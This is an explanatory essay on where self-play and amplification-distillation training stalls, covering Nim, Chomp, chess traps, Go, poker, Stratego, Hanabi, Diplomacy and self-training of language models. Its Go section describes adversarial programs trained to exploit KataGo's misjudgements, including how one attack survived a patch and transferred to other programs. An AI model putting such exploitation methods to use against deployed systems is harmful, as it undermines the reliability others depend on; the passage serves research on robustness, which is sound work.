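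In a game like Go, better play produces better labels, which improve the network further. In Nim this loop may never start. If the value estimates are no better than chance, the search can find good moves only near the end of the game, where it can play out every line. Reliable labels then have to spread backwards from those positions, and each extra heap puts the opening further from them.

### Five, six and seven heaps

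Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three sizes of Nim. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time. They compared its outputs with the known rule for perfect play.

| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 |
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
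| Positions correctly judged as won or lost | 90% | Just over 60% | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the value network was guessing, and the policy network was barely better than choosing moves at random. The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. At the starting position, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves. A search of more than four million simulations didn't help, since two of the winning moves received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (The paper also lists taking seven from the heap of 9 as a winning move, but the rule requires taking three.)

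Even with five heaps, search sometimes failed to correct the network. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the 9, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After 4.2 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. The network's evaluation of the position after that move must also have been wrong, because an accurate one would have made the search return to it. Distilling this search would reinforce the mistake, so the climb can end here because the amplified model is no longer usefully better than the raw one.

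Zhou and Riis didn't test any human players, but a person who knows the rule plays perfectly, so with seven heaps this program stalled far below the best human play. It would also lose to a simple computer program, because 645,120 positions are few enough to solve exactly.

Two further experiments were designed to separate the difficulty of parity from other problems. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap game. The tables chose the right move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice as often as the policy network, but were no better than the value network at telling won positions from lost ones. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was always to take one counter. The network learned this within ten rounds. This change removes parity but also makes the game much easier overall, so the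 comparison doesn't show that parity was the only obstacle.

The training run was also very small. If each of 500 rounds used the 100 games that Zhou and Riis describe, the program played 50,000 games, compared with 29 million in AlphaGo Zero's longest run. With seven heaps there are 49 possible first moves, so 100 simulations allow only about two per move. Zhou and Riis say they didn't try the Gumbel method, which helped MuZero learn from very small searches. They also say their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although the order makes no difference in Nim.

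The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the paper, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*. In a revised version from 2026, Zhou and Riis say they aim to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the experiments show a stall for one small system and nobody has established how far the stopping point would move with more training or a better network.

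### Would a different input solve the problem?

The best reason to doubt that this kind of program will always fail at Nim is that a small change to the input makes the rule much easier to learn. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gave a network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous position was balanced, the network can work out which columns are now odd from the one heap the opponent changed, without adding up the others. In the earlier example, the opponent reduced a heap from 5 to 2, which changed the digit in all three columns. The reply has to change the same three columns, as reducing 4 to 3 does.

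Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million examples labelled with all the winning moves. A network given only the current position found a winning move 7.9% of the time, while one also given the previous position exceeded 99.99%. The second network stayed near 54% for many passes through the data, then rose to 88% and eventually to almost 100%. A developer who stopped training at the plateau would have badly underestimated what the network could learn.

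But these networks learned from correct answers, not from self-play. The shortcut also works only when the previous position was balanced, so it helps a player keep a winning position but not find one. In games from random starting positions, the networks with two positions as input won only 59.6% of games against those with one when neither used search, and 79.5% with 200 simulations per move. Both figures include networks from early in training. Riis notes that learning from wins and losses alone remains difficult.

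He also proves that networks that see only the current position can't play perfectly as the number of heaps grows, if they have a fixed number of layers and their weights and thresholds stay within fixed limits. Ordinary networks aren't bound by those limits, and some designs outside them can compute parity. For seven heaps, a large enough network could store the right move for every position. The obstacle in self-play is therefore more likely to be learning the rule than representing it.

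### Chomp and Connect Four

The extra input doesn't help in every game that resembles Nim. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* found that adding recent positions to the input reduced the share of correct moves on a 9×10 board from 60.9% to 48.3%. A move in Chomp can remove a large area of the board, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple reply the way it does in Nim.

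Square boards may have been easier for AlphaZero because they have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves two equal arms, and then answers each of the opponent's moves with the same move on the other arm. Two-row boards also have a simple solution, but nobody knows one for rectangular boards in general.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers kept the same network and search but also trained the network on correct moves from an exact solver. On a 10×11 board, the share of correct moves in full games rose from 47.4% to 100%. The network evidently had enough capacity to play those games perfectly, so the earlier limit came from the moves and results it learned from in self-play. It still hadn't mastered the whole game, choosing correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

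In Connect Four, ordinary AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and each of its 60 games contained at least one error. Training on the solver's moves raised the match rate to 84.9% but still produced no perfect games. This seems to conflict with Neumann and Gros's result that the largest Connect Four networks came within ten Elo points of perfect play. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and may count a slower win as an error. But there were also real mistakes, since the player to move went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that the solver scored as lost for that player.

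These programs fell short of perfect play in both games. Nobody compared them with people, so the results don't show whether they were better or worse than strong human players.

### Search traps in chess

Chess once seemed poorly suited to programs that search by sampling. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) found that shallow traps were common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. In these positions, one plausible move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. An early form of Monte Carlo tree search failed to identify the traps and spent much of its time exploring unnecessarily long lines of play.

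Averaging the values of replies can hide a trap. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move. After 29 of them the player is doing well, with a value of 0.8, but the other reply wins for the opponent, giving a value of −1. The average is 0.74, although the move loses. A traditional chess program checks every reply and scores the move by the opponent's best one, so it detects the trap if it is within the program's search depth.

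A sampling search can eventually correct itself by visiting the dangerous reply more often. But after spreading 1,000 simulations evenly over the replies, it needs about 740 more of the losing line just to bring the average down to zero. It also has to find the opponent's follow-up moves, because the dangerous reply may look harmless at first.

In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), the same three researchers noted that attempts to repeat this search's success in Go had failed in other domains, such as chess. The problem varies between games. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that both kinds of search played Mancala, a family of games that includes Oware, quite well with little modification.

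AlphaZero nevertheless became superhuman at chess with a sampling search, probably because of its network. Early programs of this kind often judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, and a random opponent rarely finds the precise sequence that makes a trap work. AlphaZero instead uses a learned value estimate, and its policy directs the search towards likely replies. Distillation also helps, because when the search finds a trap, the network can learn to recognise similar ones, so that later searches examine the dangerous reply sooner.

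In Leela Chess Zero, this protection is good but incomplete. Zhou and Riis describe a position with a forced checkmate in two moves. The network gave the right first move a probability of only 16% and a wrong one 61%, but the search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions. In another position, from a game against the traditional program Stockfish, Leela examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. The network had ranked the right first move second, so the search presumably overlooked something later in the sequence. A traditional search would normally find such a checkmate almost at once.

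Traps therefore left chess programs short of perfect play but didn't keep them below human level. AlphaZero could miss some traps and still become superhuman, as long as its advantages elsewhere outweighed those mistakes.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

In Go, a program can be far stronger than any human player on average and still lose almost every game to a weak opponent that exploits its mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries learned by playing against a fixed version of KataGo and used its network to predict its replies.

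The first adversary exploited an error in how KataGo decided a game was over. Training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this attack, and trained a second adversary against the patched version. This one led KataGo to misjudge whether a large group of stones was safe.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
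|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | First | 99.9% |
| Patched | None | Second | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | Second | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million | Second | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. With 10 million it is even stronger, but it lost most of its games to the second adversary. More search seems to reduce the weakness, although the two versions aren't identical. Even 10 million positions per move didn't remove it.

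The patch fully blocked the attack it was designed for and lowered KataGo's rating in ordinary play by only about 30 Elo points, but it had no effect on the second attack. Versions of KataGo that trained against adversaries kept the weakness. The second attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The weakness may therefore come from something these programs share, not from a fault in one network.

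The adversaries are poor Go players and lose to amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. Their 95.7% win rate against KataGo would normally put them about 540 Elo points above it. No single set of ratings can describe all three results, so a program's rating can keep rising while its worst weakness remains.

Self-play is bad at finding such weaknesses because both sides use the same network. If the network doesn't detect the danger in certain positions, it has no basis for favouring moves that lead to them, so these positions rarely enter the training data.

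Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. A program may not need to be an expert if it can avoid the positions it doesn't understand. But KataGo isn't a champion by this definition either, because the adversary beats it from an empty board. KataGo plays well above human level on average, but in the worst case it loses to a person who knows the weakness. A forecast based on average results would miss this difference, which matters most where someone has an incentive to look for mistakes.

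Wang and colleagues also describe KataGo's raw network, playing without search, as comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players, and elsewhere as competitive with top professionals. The second is a higher standard, since many of Europe's top 100 are amateurs. Neither level is clearly superhuman, although KataGo is superhuman with search.

### How much room is there above human play?

Improvement can also stop near human level in games that the best people already play almost perfectly, such as checkers. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the leading human player for much of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in about four decades, so a program could hardly have outscored him by much, however long it trained.

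In a game that usually ends in a draw, a perfect player's Elo rating can be only slightly higher than a human's. Suppose a human plays 100 games against a perfect opponent.

| Human's losses (the other games are drawn) | Human's score | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 3.5 Elo points |
| 10 | 45% | 35 Elo points |
| 50 | 25% | 191 Elo points |

A checkers program that draws almost every game with the world champion may already play about as well as the game allows. A Go program that only matched the champion would have stalled, because AlphaGo Zero with search was rated nearly 1,500 points above Ke Jie, the best human player at the time, and perfect play may be much stronger still.

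Small headroom also makes it easier for a program to end up weaker than the best humans. In checkers, where Neumann and Gros found that larger networks eventually played worse, even a modest loss of strength could put a program behind a player like Tinsley. But the headroom doesn't limit how much better a program can do against everyone else. Two players might both draw every game against a perfect opponent, while one beats weaker players more often by setting them harder problems.

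A person who knows the rule for Nim can play it perfectly, so no program could become superhuman by winning more often. The seven-heap program did stall below human level, but Nim is an imperfect example of the game Ord had in mind, in which play better than the best human's is possible but iterated distillation and amplification never reaches it. Chomp on a board such as 9×10 may be a better candidate, because people have no simple rule for perfect play there and AlphaZero makes many mistakes. Testing it would require matches between such a program and people who have practised the game seriously.

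## What changes when information is hidden or players must cooperate?

In Go or Chomp, a search that knew the exact value of every position could pick the best move. When players hide cards or intentions from each other, exact values may not be enough. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser gives the winner two points if either player chose scissors, and one point otherwise.

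### Why exact values don't help

The best policy in this game is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The table shows what each move earns against an opponent who uses that mix.

| Move | Against rock (40%) | Against paper (40%) | Against scissors (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

A search that looks one move ahead and uses these averages gets zero for all three moves, so it has no way to find the 40/40/20 mix. Other mixes are worse, though. A player who always chooses rock loses a point per game to an opponent who notices and plays paper. A player who chooses each move a third of the time loses a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock.

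Amplification and distillation would stop making progress if every move had the same value, because the search would then return the network's own probabilities, according to the equation that Grill and colleagues derived for AlphaZero's search. A network with the wrong mix of moves would therefore learn nothing from the search. If the values come from games against the network's current policy, the search does favour some moves, but its preference keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, paper looks best against a network that mostly plays rock. Once the network has switched to paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again, so training can cycle.

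When information is hidden, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. A bluff in poker stops working if the player always bluffs, whereas a winning move in chess still wins if the opponent expects it. Perfect play in these hidden-information games means a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy won't lose on average to any opponent if they play each side equally often.

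### Searching over beliefs

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, avoids the problem by changing what counts as a position. They imagine a card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, 156 probabilities in all. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player really holds.

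If a player publicly announces how they will act with each possible hand, everyone can work out what their action reveals about their hand. For example, suppose a player is equally likely to hold an ace or a king, and announces that they will always raise with the ace and raise a quarter of the time with the king. After a raise, the probability that they hold the ace is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%.

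The two versions are strategically the same if all players know each other's policies, but the second has no private information. Brown and colleagues call a position in the second version a public belief state. It consists of the observations shared by all players and the probability that each player holds each card. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, every such position has a single value.

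In the rock-paper-scissors game, a player would announce probabilities r, p and s for the three moves. The value of the announcement is what the player earns after the opponent's best reply:

min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p)

This is 0 for the 40/40/20 mix, −1/3 for the equal mix and −1 for always playing rock, so the search can now distinguish good mixes from bad ones.

There are too many possible announcements to try them all, so ReBeL improves a policy in small steps. At each step, it searches a few moves ahead, uses a network to estimate the value of the beliefs that the current policy would produce there, and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. The average policy over many steps approaches an equilibrium. With T steps per search, the bound on the error of an idealised value network shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The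 search results then become training targets for the network, so ReBeL is a form of the ladder with a different kind of amplification.

Another problem is that real opponents don't announce their policies. Suppose the program calculates that its opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. It might reply with paper every time, and an opponent who knew the method would win with scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search at a random step and using the policies from that step. A single reply may favor one move too heavily, but on average the replies approximate an equilibrium.

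Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker against Dong Kim, one of the game's best human players. Across 7,500 hands, ReBeL won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), and the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.069. ReBeL was therefore probably the better player, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

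### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) used a related search over beliefs to play games with and without hidden information, and it also learned from self-play.

| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8, one second per move on four threads | Higher Elo rating |
| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | More than 1,100 Elo points ahead |
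| Go | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | Won 2 of 400 games |
| Poker | Slumbot, the strongest openly available program | Won 0.007 big blinds per hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games |

The score against AlphaZero means a deficit of about 920 Elo points, although the two programs trained on similar amounts of hardware. Schmid and colleagues suspect that their search is less efficient than AlphaZero's in games where nothing is hidden. A method that works in more games may therefore stall at a lower level of play in some of them, at least with the same amount of computation.

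In the board game Scotland Yard, a program called PimBot stopped benefiting from more search. Detectives chase a player around a map of London and see that player's location only on certain turns. PimBot guesses the hidden location and searches as if the guess were right. This method is not guaranteed to approach perfect play. Against another program, Student of Games, PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with one million, while Student of Games used only 400. PimBot also relies on hand-written rules, so its guessing may not be the only reason it stopped improving.

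ReBeL and Student of Games must track every private situation a player might be in. That is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in games with far more hidden information.

### Stratego without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can arrange them in more than 10^33 ways, far too many to list a probability for each. DeepMind (2022) said when it announced DeepNash, a Stratego program, that game-tree search didn't scale well enough for the game.

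DeepNash therefore learned from self-play without any search, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. To stop its policy from cycling, they penalised it for moving away from a reference policy. They trained the policy until it settled, then made the settled policy the new reference. In an idealised setting this process provably converges to an equilibrium, but a large neural network only approximates it.

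In April 2022, DeepNash played at an expert level against strong human players on the Gravon website, winning 42 of 50 ranked games (84%). It placed third, behind two people, on both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs.

DeepNash looked like a case of self-play stopping just below the best human Stratego players. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the cost of that effort in the millions of dollars. Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew four and lost one, for a score of 85%.

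Twenty games is a small sample, but the conditions favoured Niemeijer. He had time to look for weaknesses over the three-week match, he earned an extra $100 for each win, and Ataraxos couldn't adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

The main training run used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week. It used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash and about 1/30 as many self-play games. A better method could therefore surpass DeepNash with much less computation, so DeepNash's level of play was not a limit of self-play in Stratego.

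Part of the improvement came from how Sokota and colleagues controlled training. Ataraxos started with large changes to its policy and a strong penalty for becoming too predictable, and both shrank as training went on. When the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it learned little more, and it was often easy to exploit. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule was also crucial for avoiding a later plateau. The training schedule can therefore greatly change where the same network stalls in the same game.

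### Adding search to Stratego

Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepNash's developers had considered impractical. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program samples likely arrangements from its predictions. For each possible move, it plays out continuations from these arrangements and averages the values of the positions they reach. It then shifts its move probabilities by a limited amount, much as a training step would, but only for the current decision. Against Niemeijer, the search looked 40 moves ahead and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

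Sampling avoids listing every arrangement. Schmid and colleagues had suggested extending Student of Games in a similar way. Limiting the size of the shift also matters, because always switching to the highest-value move would make the program predictable.

But Ataraxos uses amplification only after training has finished. It generates its training games with the network alone, without search, and never trains on the results of its search. Its success shows that self-play and search can produce superhuman play in Stratego, but not that repeatedly distilling the search would work there.

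Search may not be necessary in every game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned a real-time strategy game through ordinary self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

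### Private conventions in Hanabi

Cooperation causes a different problem, because players can do well together by following habits that make no sense to anyone else. In the card game Hanabi, a team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only limited hints.

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left. This works well if both players know it, but a partner who learned that "blue" means the first card from the right will play the wrong card, even though their own convention is just as good.

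Nothing in self-play favors one of these conventions over another. Once both copies of a program use the same one, changing it in just one copy lowers the score. A search that models its partner as another copy will therefore keep the convention, and distillation will reinforce it. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports an experiment with a tiny version of Hanabi in which 30 self-play runs from different random starting points produced conventions that didn't always match.

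The same thing happens in the full game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes a self-play program that scored 23.99 with a copy of itself but 20.99 with programs that differed only in the random seed used for training. The researchers had chosen this program because it did well with other partners, so a typical one would probably have lost more points.

In the card game Hanabi, Other-Play trains a program with partners for whom the card colours have been shuffled, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working. The resulting program did significantly better with people than the one trained by self-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead trains a program to interpret its partner's actions without assuming that they follow a shared convention. The study compared the two methods in three-player games, including some with a program trained to imitate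 people.

| Method | With its own copies | With programs from other runs | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-belief learning lowered scores by about 3.5 points when a program played with copies of itself. It raised them by about three points with programs from other training runs, but by less than one point with the human imitator. Avoiding arbitrary conventions therefore makes programs from separate runs compatible, but it doesn't teach them the conventions that people use, which a good partner needs to understand.

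Beyond Hanabi, *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that self-play agents also failed when playing with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and each needs help from others to make progress. In the no-press version they can't send messages, so they have to coordinate through their moves. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn.

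Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this game without any human data. It used the standard loop of search and distillation, but with a search suited to simultaneous moves. One network proposes a few actions for each player, and the search looks for an equilibrium among them. The search also tries small changes to those actions, because the network might never propose a good one itself. The networks then train on the search's policy and values.

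DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 87% in 26 games against top players, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it. KataGo has a similar weakness in Go.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues played one program against six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would score 1/7, or about 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games.

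| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than an equal share among six SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. Two training runs of the same method were also incompatible with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the programs learning different ways to coordinate. For example, two neighbours may both benefit from attacking a third, but one has to order an attack and the other has to support exactly that attack, so they fail if each expects the other to lead.

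These results are limited evidence about how DORA would play with people, because its opponents in the seven-player games were programs. DORA did better than an equal share against the weaker of the two programs trained on human play, but it did poorly with the stronger one, so it would probably also do poorly with strong human players.

The program that started from human games used a similar search and training method, but scored more than three times as much as DORA in games with SearchBots. Its best version stopped training early and never updated the human-trained network that proposed actions during training games. This suggests that longer self-play can make a program less compatible with people even as it gets better at playing with copies of itself.

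### What does superhuman mean with partners?

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy is a sensible standard of perfect play because it protects a player against every opponent. It doesn't offer that protection in Diplomacy or Hanabi, so each DORA run may be close to an equilibrium among its own copies and still do badly when the other players follow a different one.

A single Elo rating can't describe a program's strength in these games. In Diplomacy, DORA would look far stronger than SearchBot if tested in games with six DORAs, but no better than average in games with six SearchBots. In Hanabi, a team of identical programs can outscore a human team, yet one of those programs makes a human team worse. Calling a program superhuman in these games therefore means little without saying who else is playing. If the program is meant to work with people, the test should be whether a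 team does better with it than with a skilled person in its place.

Having more than two players doesn't always cause this problem. Self-play was enough for superhuman results in six-player poker, where players have less need to coordinate. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* shows that self-play does well against unfamiliar opponents when a game is close to a collection of two-player contests, but Tiny Hanabi is far from such a collection.

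### A lasting stall or a delay?

In poker and Stratego, hidden information delayed superhuman play until researchers changed the method. AlphaZero's search was unsuitable for poker, and searching over beliefs solved that problem. In Stratego, DeepNash's ranking was not the limit for self-play, since Ataraxos surpassed it only about three years later with much less computation.

The limit in Hanabi and seven-player Diplomacy is more lasting if a program trains only with its own copies but must play well with people. More computation can make the program better at its own conventions, but the program can't learn from it which of several equally good conventions people have chosen. Similarly, a driver who knew exactly how cars work still wouldn't know which side of the road to use in an unfamiliar country.

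Programs can get that information from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a search that penalises policies for moving too far from a network trained to imitate people. The search predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation network and played much better. Schmid and colleagues report that a later program, Cicero, reached human level in the full seven-player game, including negotiation, using language models. A program could also learn its partners' conventions by watching them during a game.

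Seven-player Diplomacy is therefore a good candidate for the kind of game Ord had in mind, but only for a program that trains from scratch against itself. DORA, which trained this way, became very strong in games with copies of itself. Against six copies of SearchBot, the stronger of the two programs that had learned from human games, it scored less than an equal share of one seventh.

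## Where have language models trained on their own improved answers stopped?

In small published experiments, language models that repeatedly train on their own best answers usually stop improving within about three rounds, and some then get worse. Training has gone much further in a few larger projects that could check answers reliably.

### The ladder in language models

Developers can amplify a language model in several ways, each with its own form of distillation.

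| Amplification | Distillation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | Train the model to answer sooner or immediately |
| Making many attempts and selecting the best | Train it on the selected attempts |
| Using extra information, such as the correct answer or notes on an earlier attempt | Train it to behave the same way without that information |
| Searching over partial solutions | Train it on the solutions that the search finds |

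Most repeated experiments use selection or extra information, and the distilled model still writes out its reasoning. "Raw model" here therefore means the model with a single attempt and no outside help. Training makes that attempt more likely to succeed, but it doesn't produce the immediate answers that Ord's proposal would require.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Selecting the best attempts only helps if something can tell good answers from bad ones. When no outside check exists, the model can judge its own answers, in the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this adds. Let J(f) be the average score of model f on a task, and let f_V be the distribution of answers that remains after a verifier V has rejected some of them. The generation-verification gap is

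gap(f, V) = J(f_V) − J(f)

If a model gets 40% of its answers right, and 64% of the answers it accepts are right, the gap is 24 percentage points. Dividing this by the 60 points left for improvement gives a relative gap of 40%.

Retraining on the accepted answers then improves the score by at least the gap minus ε, where ε is the largest difference between the retrained model's score and the score of the accepted answers. The same balance between gain and distillation loss determines where improvement stops in a game. Song and colleagues note that ε is often small for language models, so further improvement depends mainly on whether the verifier still selects better answers.

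An invented example shows how the gap can close while the model still makes mistakes. On 70% of questions, the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On the other 30% of questions, a wrong answer looks plausible, so the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Each round trains the model to reproduce the accepted answers perfectly.

| Round | Right answers, ordinary questions | Right answers, misleading questions | All questions | At least one right answer in ten attempts |
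|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 34% | 96% |
| 1 | 64% | 15% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 83% | 11% | 61% | 91% |
| 3 | 93% | 8% | 67% | 87% |

The score levels off near 70%. By then the model always answers the misleading questions wrongly, so the verifier has no right answers to them left to select. The last column falls throughout because the model gradually stops giving right answers that it used to give occasionally.

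### Two or three rounds

Song and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the loop with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judged their own answers after reasoning about them. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model instead labelled answers as correct or incorrect without reasoning, the gap fell almost to zero after one round.

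The two smaller models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, because training taught them to put their answers in the required format as well as improving their maths. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. Song and colleagues suggest that it failed to identify rare right answers and converged on wrong ones.

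The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, self-checking added less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't verify it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and selecting among its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on the puzzles, so a weak model can fail to improve even on a task like sudoku, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

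Song and colleagues also tried using one model to check another's answers. Stronger verifiers widened the gap, while stronger generators narrowed it because their mistakes were harder to detect. A loop that improves only the generator will therefore tend to close the gap. Combining different kinds of checks can widen it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, two checks gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points when used separately, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

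### Learning from the correct answer

A verifier can't help if none of the model's attempts is right. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this by showing the model the correct answer and asking it to write the reasoning that leads to it. They kept the reasoning only if the model could use it to reach the answer again. During training, they removed the steps one at a time from the end, until the model had to solve the problem from the question alone.

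They applied this to problems that each model had failed in all eight attempts, and repeated the process three times. The models had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives their average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
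| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three models peaked in the second round, but the later declines in the two Qwen models are too small to be strong evidence that they got worse. One of the benchmarks, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the six-benchmark average by more than half a point. Llama's decline is more convincing because its score on GSM8K fell from 80.5% to 73.3%.

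Some problems remained unsolved because the model couldn't explain the correct answer even after seeing it. In one case, it worked through the problem incorrectly and attached the right answer at the end. Liu and colleagues think such models sometimes lack knowledge they would have needed to learn before this stage. About 10% of the unsolved problems had errors in the answer key, so the model couldn't have solved them properly with any amount of training.

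### Loops that rise and then fall

Training on correct solutions can also make easy problems dominate the data. If a model solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 10%, the easy problem supplies nine times as many training examples. *Better, Faster* (2026) suggests this is one reason two common self-training methods, STaR and ReST-EM, improved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions at first and then made it worse. A version that collected more difficult examples improved the model in all five rounds, though by less each time. *Better, Faster* interprets the shrinking gains as a sign of an upper limit, but they alone don't show where a limit lies.

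A model can collapse even when a program checks its answers. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, rewarding only code that passed. Training ran for ten campaigns of 20 steps each. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The problems came from the same distribution throughout, so the models weren't forgetting one task while learning another. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights or behaviour didn't prevent the collapse.

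The simplest remedy Lin tested was to save the model at its peak and continue from there. This keeps the damage out of the next campaign but doesn't make the training method stable. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, so another algorithm might not collapse the same way.

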